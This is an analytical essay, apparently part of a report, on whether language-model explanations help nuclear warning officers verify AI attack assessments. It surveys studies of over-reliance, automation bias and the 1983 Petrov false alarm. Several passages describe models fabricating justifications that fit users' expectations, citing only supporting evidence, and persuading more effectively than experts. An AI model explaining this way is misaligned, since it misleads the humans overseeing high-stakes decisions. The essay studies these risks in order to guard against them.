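An officer who cannot find out what produced the 80% can still check whether the three stated reasons are true and whether they point to an attack. The officer is then treating the reasons as a justification for believing the answer, rather than as an explanation of why the model gave it. Checking them requires the infrared frames but not the model's activations.

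People routinely rely on justifications that don't record how someone reached a conclusion. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a sketch and find the proof a month later. The proof doesn't show how the idea arose, but a colleague can still check it line by line.

An unfaithful explanation can also help in a warning centre. Suppose that in the invented case the senior analyst's note pushed the figure up to 80%, but the model's explanation cited the fact that one of the three launches came from a base 400 km outside the announced test range, with links to the track and the test notice. This would not explain the 80%, but the officer could open both records, confirm the distance and learn something that might otherwise have taken several minutes to find. A faithful explanation could be less useful. If the detector combined 300 unnamed measurements, an accurate list of them would give the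 officer nothing to check in time.

### Explanations as aids to verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's recommendation. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The paper limits this claim to single decisions and accepts that faithful explanations can help people debug a system or learn its habits over time.

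They illustrate the argument with an AI that answers whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If it answers only "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether the path goes through a wall. This helps even when the AI is less accurate than the person, who then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path fails. In many computer science problems, too, finding a solution may take extremely long but checking a proposed one is quick.

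Finding an error in an explanation does not show that its conclusion is false. An officer who finds that the model misread the heading has lost one reason to believe in an attack, but has not ruled one out.

The evidence comes from 29 results in earlier experiments. In 21, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing. The other five, which include maze solving and trivia questions, showed a clear gain, and they are the only ones in which Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Most of the other explanations showed which inputs had influenced the answer, much like the heat maps that engineers use on image detectors.

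The match between verifiability and success is suspiciously neat, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and the boundary between verifiable and unverifiable is not obvious. They class written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment, but interactive rationales for long multiple-choice questions as verifiable in another. The five successes also come from tasks with a definite answer that people can recognize. The collection is therefore good evidence about where explanations help, but weaker evidence that they help because people can verify the answer.

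Fok and Weld admit that many tasks have no such answer. They borrow a distinction from psychology between intellective tasks, where one person can demonstrate the right answer to another, and judgmental tasks, where nobody can. Determining whether a track points towards the United States is an intellective task, but determining what the adversary's leaders intend is mostly a judgmental one, even with an explanation.

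### Later work on the argument

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Let R be the best average result that a perfect reasoner could achieve with given information. They prove that

R(inputs, answer, explanation) = R(inputs, answer)

Software computes the explanation from the inputs and the answer, so the explanation cannot contain any information that they lack. It can help people only because people miss some of what is in the inputs when they read them on their own.

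This supports Fok and Weld's view that readers need the underlying evidence, but it also allows for explanations that improve the decision without verifying the 80%, such as a sentence that directs the officer to the launch from outside the test range. Guo and colleagues also measure how much could be gained beyond what the person's own judgement already captures. A line about the adversary's alert state adds nothing if the officer has known about it for days.

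Language models can also justify wrong answers as fluently as right ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether readers can tell the two apart. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader would have judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the share of correct verdicts in each group, averaged over the four. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

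In their small human study, 19 students judged answers to competition-level maths problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The gap is about four of the 152 judgements in each condition, so the study gives little reason to think that justifications do harm, but it shows no benefit from them.

For the rest of their work, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as readers. More accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Neither rewriting the justifications in a different style nor wording them to match the model's real confidence helped. Outside information did help. For maths problems, it came from comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions, from an external fact-check.

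A warning centre could easily make the same comparison by running the model ten times on the same data and showing the officer where the runs disagree, for example on whether the announced test window starts at 02:00 or 16:00 GMT.

### How much a good explanation should count

Suppose that the officer starts at even odds that an assessment is right. The model produces a good-sounding explanation for 95% of its right assessments and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong assessments, 185 sound good, and 95 of those are right:

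95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%

A good explanation has raised the officer's confidence by one percentage point. Making all the explanations more eloquent would not help, because the wrong ones would become more eloquent too.

Now suppose that the officer checks the explanations, and that this exposes enough bad ones that only 40 of the 100 wrong assessments still pass:

95 / (95 + 40) ≈ 70%

A failed check is even more informative. Five right assessments and 60 wrong ones fail, so the chance that an assessment that fails the check is right drops to 5 / 65, or about 8%.

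These figures assume that checking never rejects a correct assessment that sounded good. Fok and Weld warn that an AI may be right for the wrong reason. If 15 of the 95 correct assessments fail the check because the model gave bad reasons for them, passing raises confidence only to 67%. A failed assessment still has a 25% chance of being correct, so an officer could not simply dismiss it.

The officer also has to know how often wrong assessments come with good explanations. An officer who believes that only 20 of 100 wrong assessments would come with such a good explanation will conclude that 95 of 115 assessments explained this well are correct, or 83%, without having checked anything. Testers can prevent this mistake by showing officers the explanations the model wrote for cases it got wrong.

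Even odds may be too high a starting point, since false alarms are far more common than attacks. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, an explanation that passes the same check raises the chance of a real attack from 0.1% to about 0.24%. To raise it to even odds, a check would have to reject about 999 of every 1,000 false alarms. A commander reading the model's reasons will not catch that many, though a separate radar might.

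### Sorting the three reasons

The officer can check the heading within minutes. The track is a series of positions on a map, and anyone with training can see whether they lead towards the United States. If the model has reversed a direction or confused two tracks, the mistake will probably be visible.

A commander usually won't be able to check the plume match right away. Specialists would have to compare how the plume brightened and faded with recordings of earlier launches, and they may need hours to distinguish an intercontinental missile from a space rocket. A detector built on prototypes could shorten this by showing the new plume beside the closest recordings, so that a trained officer might spot a poor match at once.

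The adversary's alert state is the hardest to check. The officer can confirm the wording of the intelligence report in under a minute, and analysts may establish over the following days whether the adversary moved its forces. But nobody can check during the alert whether the higher alert state means an attack is coming, because countries raise their alert state when they fear an attack as well as when they plan one.

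Checks on the heading and the plume are also limited because they only compare the model's text with the satellite data. They can expose a model that misread good data, but not one that correctly read bad data. In the calculation above, 90 of the 100 wrong assessments sounded good. Suppose the model misread good data in 50 of these and correctly read bad data in the other 40. A perfect check against the satellite data would remove the 50 and leave the 40, so the officer could not get beyond 70% without evidence from another source.

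### What an officer can read in three minutes

Suppose that the officer reads 240 words a minute and has three minutes before the conference call needs an assessment. A model that reasons at length might write 10,000 words:

10,000 / 240 ≈ 42 minutes

In three minutes the officer could read about 720 words, or 7% of the text. Even the roughly 1,200 words that Payne's models wrote on each turn of their simulated crises would take five minutes to read.

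Reading a sample of the reasoning is a poor substitute for reading all of it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that errors tend to be scattered through long reasoning, and that checking a statement often requires premises from elsewhere in the text. If one sentence is wrong and the officer reads a random 7% of the reasoning, the chance of missing that sentence is about 93%.

The officer also cannot spend all three minutes reading. If opening and examining a record takes 40 seconds, three checks take two minutes and leave only one minute for reading, enough for 240 words. Messmer (2025) worries in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that operators may have too little time or information to challenge a wrong output. Shortening the explanation saves time but does not supply missing information.

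A better layout can also help people check a model's reasoning. In an experiment reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged whether a model's reasoning was correct. They were right 73.5% of the time with an ordinary chain of thought and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the steps, and the interactive formats also saved time. But the task was to find faults within the reasoning, and a graph would not show an officer whether the satellite data behind the first step were sound.

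### What would have helped Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, saw the word "launch" on a red screen. The system then reported four more launches. Petrov recalled thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that it had rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He correctly judged the alert to be a false alarm.

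*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause of the false alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile field at Malmstrom in Montana at a shallow angle. At that moment, the satellite, the field and the sun were in line. High clouds over the field probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. As more clouds caught the light, the number of reported launches rose to five.

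An explanation could have helped Petrov by showing that all five detections came from one satellite, that the sun was directly behind the missile field from that satellite's position, and that no other sensor had detected a missile. He could have checked the sun's position in astronomical tables, without trusting the warning software. It would also have helped to know that the satellites had joined the command system only that year. Clouds can reflect sunlight toward the satellites in this way near the autumn equinox, and this was probably the system's first one in service.

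An explanation probably would not have identified the sun as the likely cause. The designers had chosen the shallow viewing angle to keep reflected sunlight out, so a model trained on their documents might well have cited the angle as a reason to rule out reflections. It is more realistic to require every alert to list the sensors involved and their position relative to the sun, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

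A fluent but wrong explanation could easily have read: "Five launches have come from Malmstrom, a known missile base. The infrared signals match missile exhaust and have passed every automatic check, including the filter for reflected sunlight. NATO is preparing an exercise that involves nuclear weapons, and relations with Washington are very bad." Almost everything in it except the launches is true. The signals had passed the checks, of which Petrov remembered 28 or 29. But according to RFE/RL, the program that should have filtered out the sun's reflections had failed, so passing that check was not evidence of a launch.

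The fluent version could have addressed Petrov's doubts. By most accounts, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellite technology and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The fluent version could have included the counterargument that a few missiles might come first, to blind the radars before the main attack, and that radar would not detect them for several minutes. This argument is reasonable, since in 1995 Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile, and Forden and colleagues think its course made it look like a strike meant to blind the radars.

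Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. If wrong explanations sound good 90% of the time, the fluent text should have raised his estimate only to about 51%. Checking would have confirmed its facts about the base, the checks and the NATO exercise, but none of them would have helped him tell sunlight from a missile.

### True reasons that mislead

A model can also mislead by citing only the evidence that supports its answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who checks each highlighted phrase will find nothing wrong, and has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake.

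In the invented case, the model's three reasons do not mention the announced missile tests, which cover two of the three launches. The officer could verify all three reasons and never learn about the tests. Links to the cited records would not help, because the test notice is not among them. The officer would need a list of the inputs the model received but did not cite, or a separate search for evidence against an attack.

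The selection may also follow the reader's expectations. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI in military decision support, warns that language models fabricate justifications that tend to match users' expectations. During a crisis, officers already expect hostile behaviour from the adversary, so a one-sided case for an attack is unlikely to seem odd to them.

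Several true reasons can also rest on one faulty source. Suppose that the plume, the heading and the alert state are each three times as likely to appear in an attack as in a false alarm. If they are independent, together they raise even odds of an attack to 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), which leaves a 4% chance of a false alarm. But the plume and the heading both come from the satellites. If any fault that produces one also produces the other, they count as a single reason. The odds are then 9 to 1, and the chance of a false alarm is 10%. Probasco and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which one sensor floods the data stream and both people and computers give it too much weight.

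The 1979 training tape is the extreme case of a single faulty source. Forden and colleagues write that American leaders discovered the mistake only when they viewed the raw data from the warning satellites, which showed no launches. A link from an explanation to its evidence would have exposed the error only if it led to that raw data, because the data in the computer running the tape showed a detailed and convincing attack.

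### Formats that make checking easier

For the invented case, a display designed for checking might look like this:

> Infrared satellites, the only source so far, have detected three heat sources since 03:10 GMT (links: tracks, frames). There was no radar coverage before 03:18. All three are heading towards the United States, and one came from a base outside the announced test range (link: test notice), which suggests an attack. An attack is less likely because the other two came from the test range during the announced hours, and because three missiles would be a small first strike. We don't know whether the satellites share a fault. The estimated likelihood of an attack would fall if there is no radar track by 03:20, and rise if there are launches from other bases.

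This is just under 90 words, which the officer could read in about 22 seconds. The links should open the original sensor data at the relevant moment, since a link to another summary would only give the officer more text to check. The officer is also more likely to check the explanation if doing so is easy. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues which suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit.

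The display leaves out the 80%, which has no track record. Probasco and colleagues recommend replacing a bare prediction such as "a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement of how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past. A warning centre could do this only for parts of the assessment. For example, the display could report that of 60 recorded launches with a similar plume, 52 were intercontinental missiles and eight were space rockets. If the military wants to keep the 80%, it should at least label the figure as untested.

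Presenting evidence against an attack makes selective citation harder. Fok and Weld describe systems that recommend nothing and instead set out evidence for and against several options. In another version of their maze, the question is which of three exits has the shortest path. A drawing of the path to one exit is almost useless, but drawings of the shortest paths to all three would let a person compare them. Fok and Weld conjecture that this approach would help, but have not tested it. The officer would see the best case for each of four possibilities: an attack, a missile test, a space launch and a sensor fault. Four cases take longer to read than one, and a model that favours the attack explanation may write weak cases for the other three.

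The line about what would change the estimate gives the officer something to look for at 03:20. But the model can easily get this line wrong, as Javadov's experiments with missing cameras showed. Testers can check it before deployment by giving the model invented radar results and comparing the change in its estimate with the change predicted on the display.

Ordinary software could fill in much of this display, because the detection times, the sensors involved, the start of radar coverage and the list of announced tests all come from records it can look up. A buyer would do well to have ordinary software produce those lines instead of the language model, so that the officer can use the few available checks on the sentences the model wrote.

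## How explanations change the reader's trust

A display that makes checking easy does not help if the officer believes the explanation without checking it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have given people AI advice with and without explanations and counted how often they followed the advice.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

These experiments mostly measure reliance, meaning whether people act on advice, which can differ from how much they say they trust it. An officer who receives an assessment can accept or reject it, and the assessment can be right or wrong:

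| | Officer accepts it | Officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Assessment is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. This measure would penalize a warning officer for accepting wrong assessments even when no available evidence could have exposed them. It also needs a matching measure of under-reliance, since an officer who rejected every assessment would score 0% despite rejecting every correct warning of an attack.

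Researchers call over-reliance on machines automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, people act on wrong guidance, as when an officer passes on a false "attack likely" warning. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system raised no alert. The paper also describes the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and gives the *Vincennes* as an example. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

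### Following right and wrong advice more often

The best-known result comes from Bansal and colleagues (2021) and predates today's language models. They used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so following the AI blindly brought no advantage. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

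*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, reports a similar pattern for richer displays of advice. Between two of the displays, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The fall was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that richer displays helped people tell right advice from wrong.

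Whether such a shift does harm depends on how often the advice is right. If *q* is the share of right advice, and following right advice and overriding wrong advice both count as correct decisions, the change in accuracy in percentage points is

change = 9.6 × q − 8.4 × (1 − q)

When software is right 75% of the time, people gain about five points. When it is right 25% of the time, they lose about four, and they break even at 47%. Most office software is right more than 47% of the time, so a display that makes its users more compliant will usually appear to work. Warning alarms are mostly false, so greater compliance would make officers worse at judging them.

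*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares the kinds of explanation that language models now give. Each participant, a high-school graduate, saw eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them correct. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation, which was either the full reasoning, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

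| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and his co-authors conclude that reasoning and post-hoc explanations increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly, and only for the one-sided argument. Full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, which is an improvement. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was 21 points, the same as with the arguments for and against.

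People who read the arguments for and against accepted fewer wrong answers (46.9% rather than 54.2%), which still makes those arguments look more attractive where most alarms are false. But each group had only 25 people and about 100 wrong answers to judge, so the difference could easily be chance.

The participants were also poor judges of which explanations had informed them. In 56.5% of cases, they said the full reasoning helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For the one-sided argument, the figure was 83%, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument after R1 had answered. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and their verdicts were right only 55.8% of the time.

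According to Palod and colleagues, participants in a study of explanation length and user confidence by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. So adding a well-tested confidence score to the explanation might not help the officer much either.

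### Flaws that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a chain of thought. Each of 800 online participants saw one picture with a short text about a moral situation, along with a model's reasoning and verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail.

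Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the contradictory cases and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact cases. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as those who read intact reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7.

Failing to find a missing step is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. Out of 100 explanations with a missing step and 100 intact ones, readers would find no fault in about 61 and 85 respectively:

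61 / (61 + 85) ≈ 42%

The chance of an omission has fallen only from 50% to 42%. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of it. In the invented case, the three reasons on the screen omit the announced missile tests.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when it used words such as "might" and "possibly", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "clear". These rates seem to include cases where the reasoning was intact, so part of the drop may be fewer false reports of errors. The confident wording did not change how much people said they trusted the model, so asking users about their trust would not have revealed the effect. The experiment did not measure whether people would act on the verdicts, and moral questions often lack an agreed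 answer.

Layout may matter as well. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people recruited in university classes look for planted errors in short solutions by GPT-5. Participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions when the reasoning was plain step-by-step. With a format that set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions, although more of them named this format as their favourite.

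Each person saw each format only once in this part of the experiment, so the difference in false reports could be as small as two people versus five. Interactive graphs have helped readers find errors, so structure is not always a drawback. Still, a buyer who chooses the layout officers like best may not get the one that helps them most.

### When the officer knows something the model does not

A duty officer may know that a training exercise is under way when the model has no record of it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied a similar situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 online participants playing hiring managers.

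1. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions.
2. For each new candidate, they made a decision alone, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again.
3. For the first 20 candidates, both they and the model had ratings for education and experience.
4. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it.

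One group saw no reasoning, one saw brief reasoning and one saw extensive reasoning. In the second half, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the model 77.3% of the time. Agreement was 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, so the length of the reasoning made almost no difference to agreement. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

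The improvement may have been smaller partly because seeing the reasoning had already raised accuracy slightly in the first half, leaving less room to improve. Still, the rise in agreement suggests that an officer who reads the model's three reasons might give less weight to the exercise, even after being reminded that the model has no record of it. The effect was modest, about four points, but participants had only a few cents at stake and no reason to hurry.

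### Experiments on nuclear and military decisions

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people were put in a position much like Petrov's. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators suggested low risk, but an AI system put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

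Among participants whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had raised a clearly unreasonable alarm in an earlier crisis. These percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the effect is large but is based on few launches. No group received human advice, so some of the effect may come from deferring to any adviser with a good record.

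The thesis varied whether people had an AI and whether the AI had failed before, but it did not vary the AI's explanation. Its results therefore cannot show whether giving reasons would have made the false warning more persuasive or easier to reject.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most experienced. A short introductory course might therefore leave officers more likely to over-rely on AI than no course would.

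Their hypotheses concern experience, trust, self-confidence and how much testing the adviser had undergone, but not whether explanations change any of this. The experiments closest to nuclear warning therefore provide little evidence about explanations. Those that do test explanations use exam questions, moral dilemmas and job candidates.

### How far persuading differs from explaining

Language models can be very persuasive when asked to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and debaters who had competed in world championships. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had researched their topics beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses.

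The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Hackenburg's team found in earlier experiments that filling messages with facts mattered more than tailoring them to the individual.

Persuasion is hard to distinguish from explanation by reading the text, since both can supply relevant facts. The difference shows only when the AI's assessment is wrong, because a useful explanation should then make the officer less likely to agree, while persuasion still aims for agreement. Testers therefore have to include cases where the assessment is wrong.

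A warning system differs from these experiments because its designers don't instruct it to win an argument, and the officer reads a screen instead of debating. The difference narrows if the officer types "why?" several times, or if the developer has trained the model on officers' ratings of its explanations. A word limit would reduce the persuasive advantage the model gains from saying more, though it might also remove a fact the officer needed.

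### Explanations that reduced over-reliance

Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, and that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its suggested path went through a wall.

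Drawing the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the hardest ones, which had 50 squares on each side. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than showing the answer alone. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance.

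Two of these findings suggest that explanations could help in nuclear warning, where the task is hard and the stakes are enormous. But an officer with three minutes can spare much less time for each check than someone doing a puzzle at home. The written format failed in the experiment, and language models usually produce text, although most prose is easier to follow than a long list of turns. More fundamentally, every wrong path in the experiment visibly crossed a wall, but an explanation based on faulty satellite data may contain no visible mistake.

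Links to evidence may help for the same reason the drawn path does. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

### Procedures that might survive an alert

A command centre could also change what officers do before or after they see an explanation, but some of these procedures take more time than an alert allows.

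An officer could record their own estimate from the satellite data before the software showed its 80% figure, which would take perhaps 20 seconds. There is time for this, but Chen and colleagues' participants always decided alone first, and seeing the model's reasoning still increased their agreement with it. Because all of them did this, the experiment can't show whether deciding first reduced the effect. The record would also let a general on the conference call see when the officer and the model were not two independent judges, for example if the officer moved from 30% to 70% after reading the model's reasons.

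Some interfaces delay the AI's explanation to encourage people to think for themselves. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that such measures made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. In a warning centre, a delay would use up scarce time and could make staff more likely to reject a real warning.

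**Showing arguments for and against.** Reading 120 words on each side would take about a minute, a third of the officer's time. The arguments might also unsettle an officer who had already judged correctly. In Palod's experiment, people who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments on both sides, though these figures come from very few judgements.

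In the thesis experiment, participants who had already seen the AI fail launched about as rarely as those without an AI. Practising with a system that fails is one of the most promising procedures because it takes no time during an alert. But the warning in the experiment's final crisis was false. Participants who had seen a failure might also have rejected a true warning, so drills would need to include both true and false warnings.

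A second model could check the first model's reasoning for omissions within seconds. Park and colleagues found that a model given a list of error types detected 79% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of intact reasoning. Instructions aimed specifically at omissions raised these rates to 90% and 50%, but officers would soon learn to ignore a model that wrongly flagged half of all intact reasoning. The second model might also defer to the first. When GPT-4 replaced the human participants in the thesis experiment, it struck in none of ten runs of the final crisis without AI advice and in four of ten with it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so a buyer would need to repeat the test with current models.

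### From volunteers to trained crews

Nearly all these participants were members of the public or students, and trained officers may behave differently. The best evidence that they do comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point the same identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education.

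This is encouraging, but Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that it does not establish that military training was the cause. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. Cadets also have not spent years working with a system that is almost always right.

That experience may matter more than training. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* in January 2025, Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, warned that a nuclear warning system might perform well throughout peacetime, so that its crew came to trust it, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

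Trained crews have over-relied on automation before. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. They blame both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Expertise could make a reader harder or easier to convince with an explanation. An officer who knows satellite data well may spot a bad reason that a volunteer would miss. But Chen and colleagues point out that experts might find an AI more convincing if it uses the authoritative jargon of their field.

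Officers also need to learn when a system is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an assistant's reliability when they received the correct answers, but not without feedback. In some earlier experiments, people could judge advisers without feedback, for example by comparing the advice with what they partly knew. A warning crew gets feedback on false alarms within about half an hour, when nothing lands, but it can get feedback on correct warnings of an attack only in drills.

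The missing experiment would give warning officers true and false alerts under a realistic time limit and vary only the explanation. It could be feasible in size. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance of false alerts from 54% to 47% would require about 800 judgements of false alerts per group. If each officer judged 20 false alerts, each group would need about 40 officers, or somewhat more because one officer's judgements tend to be similar.
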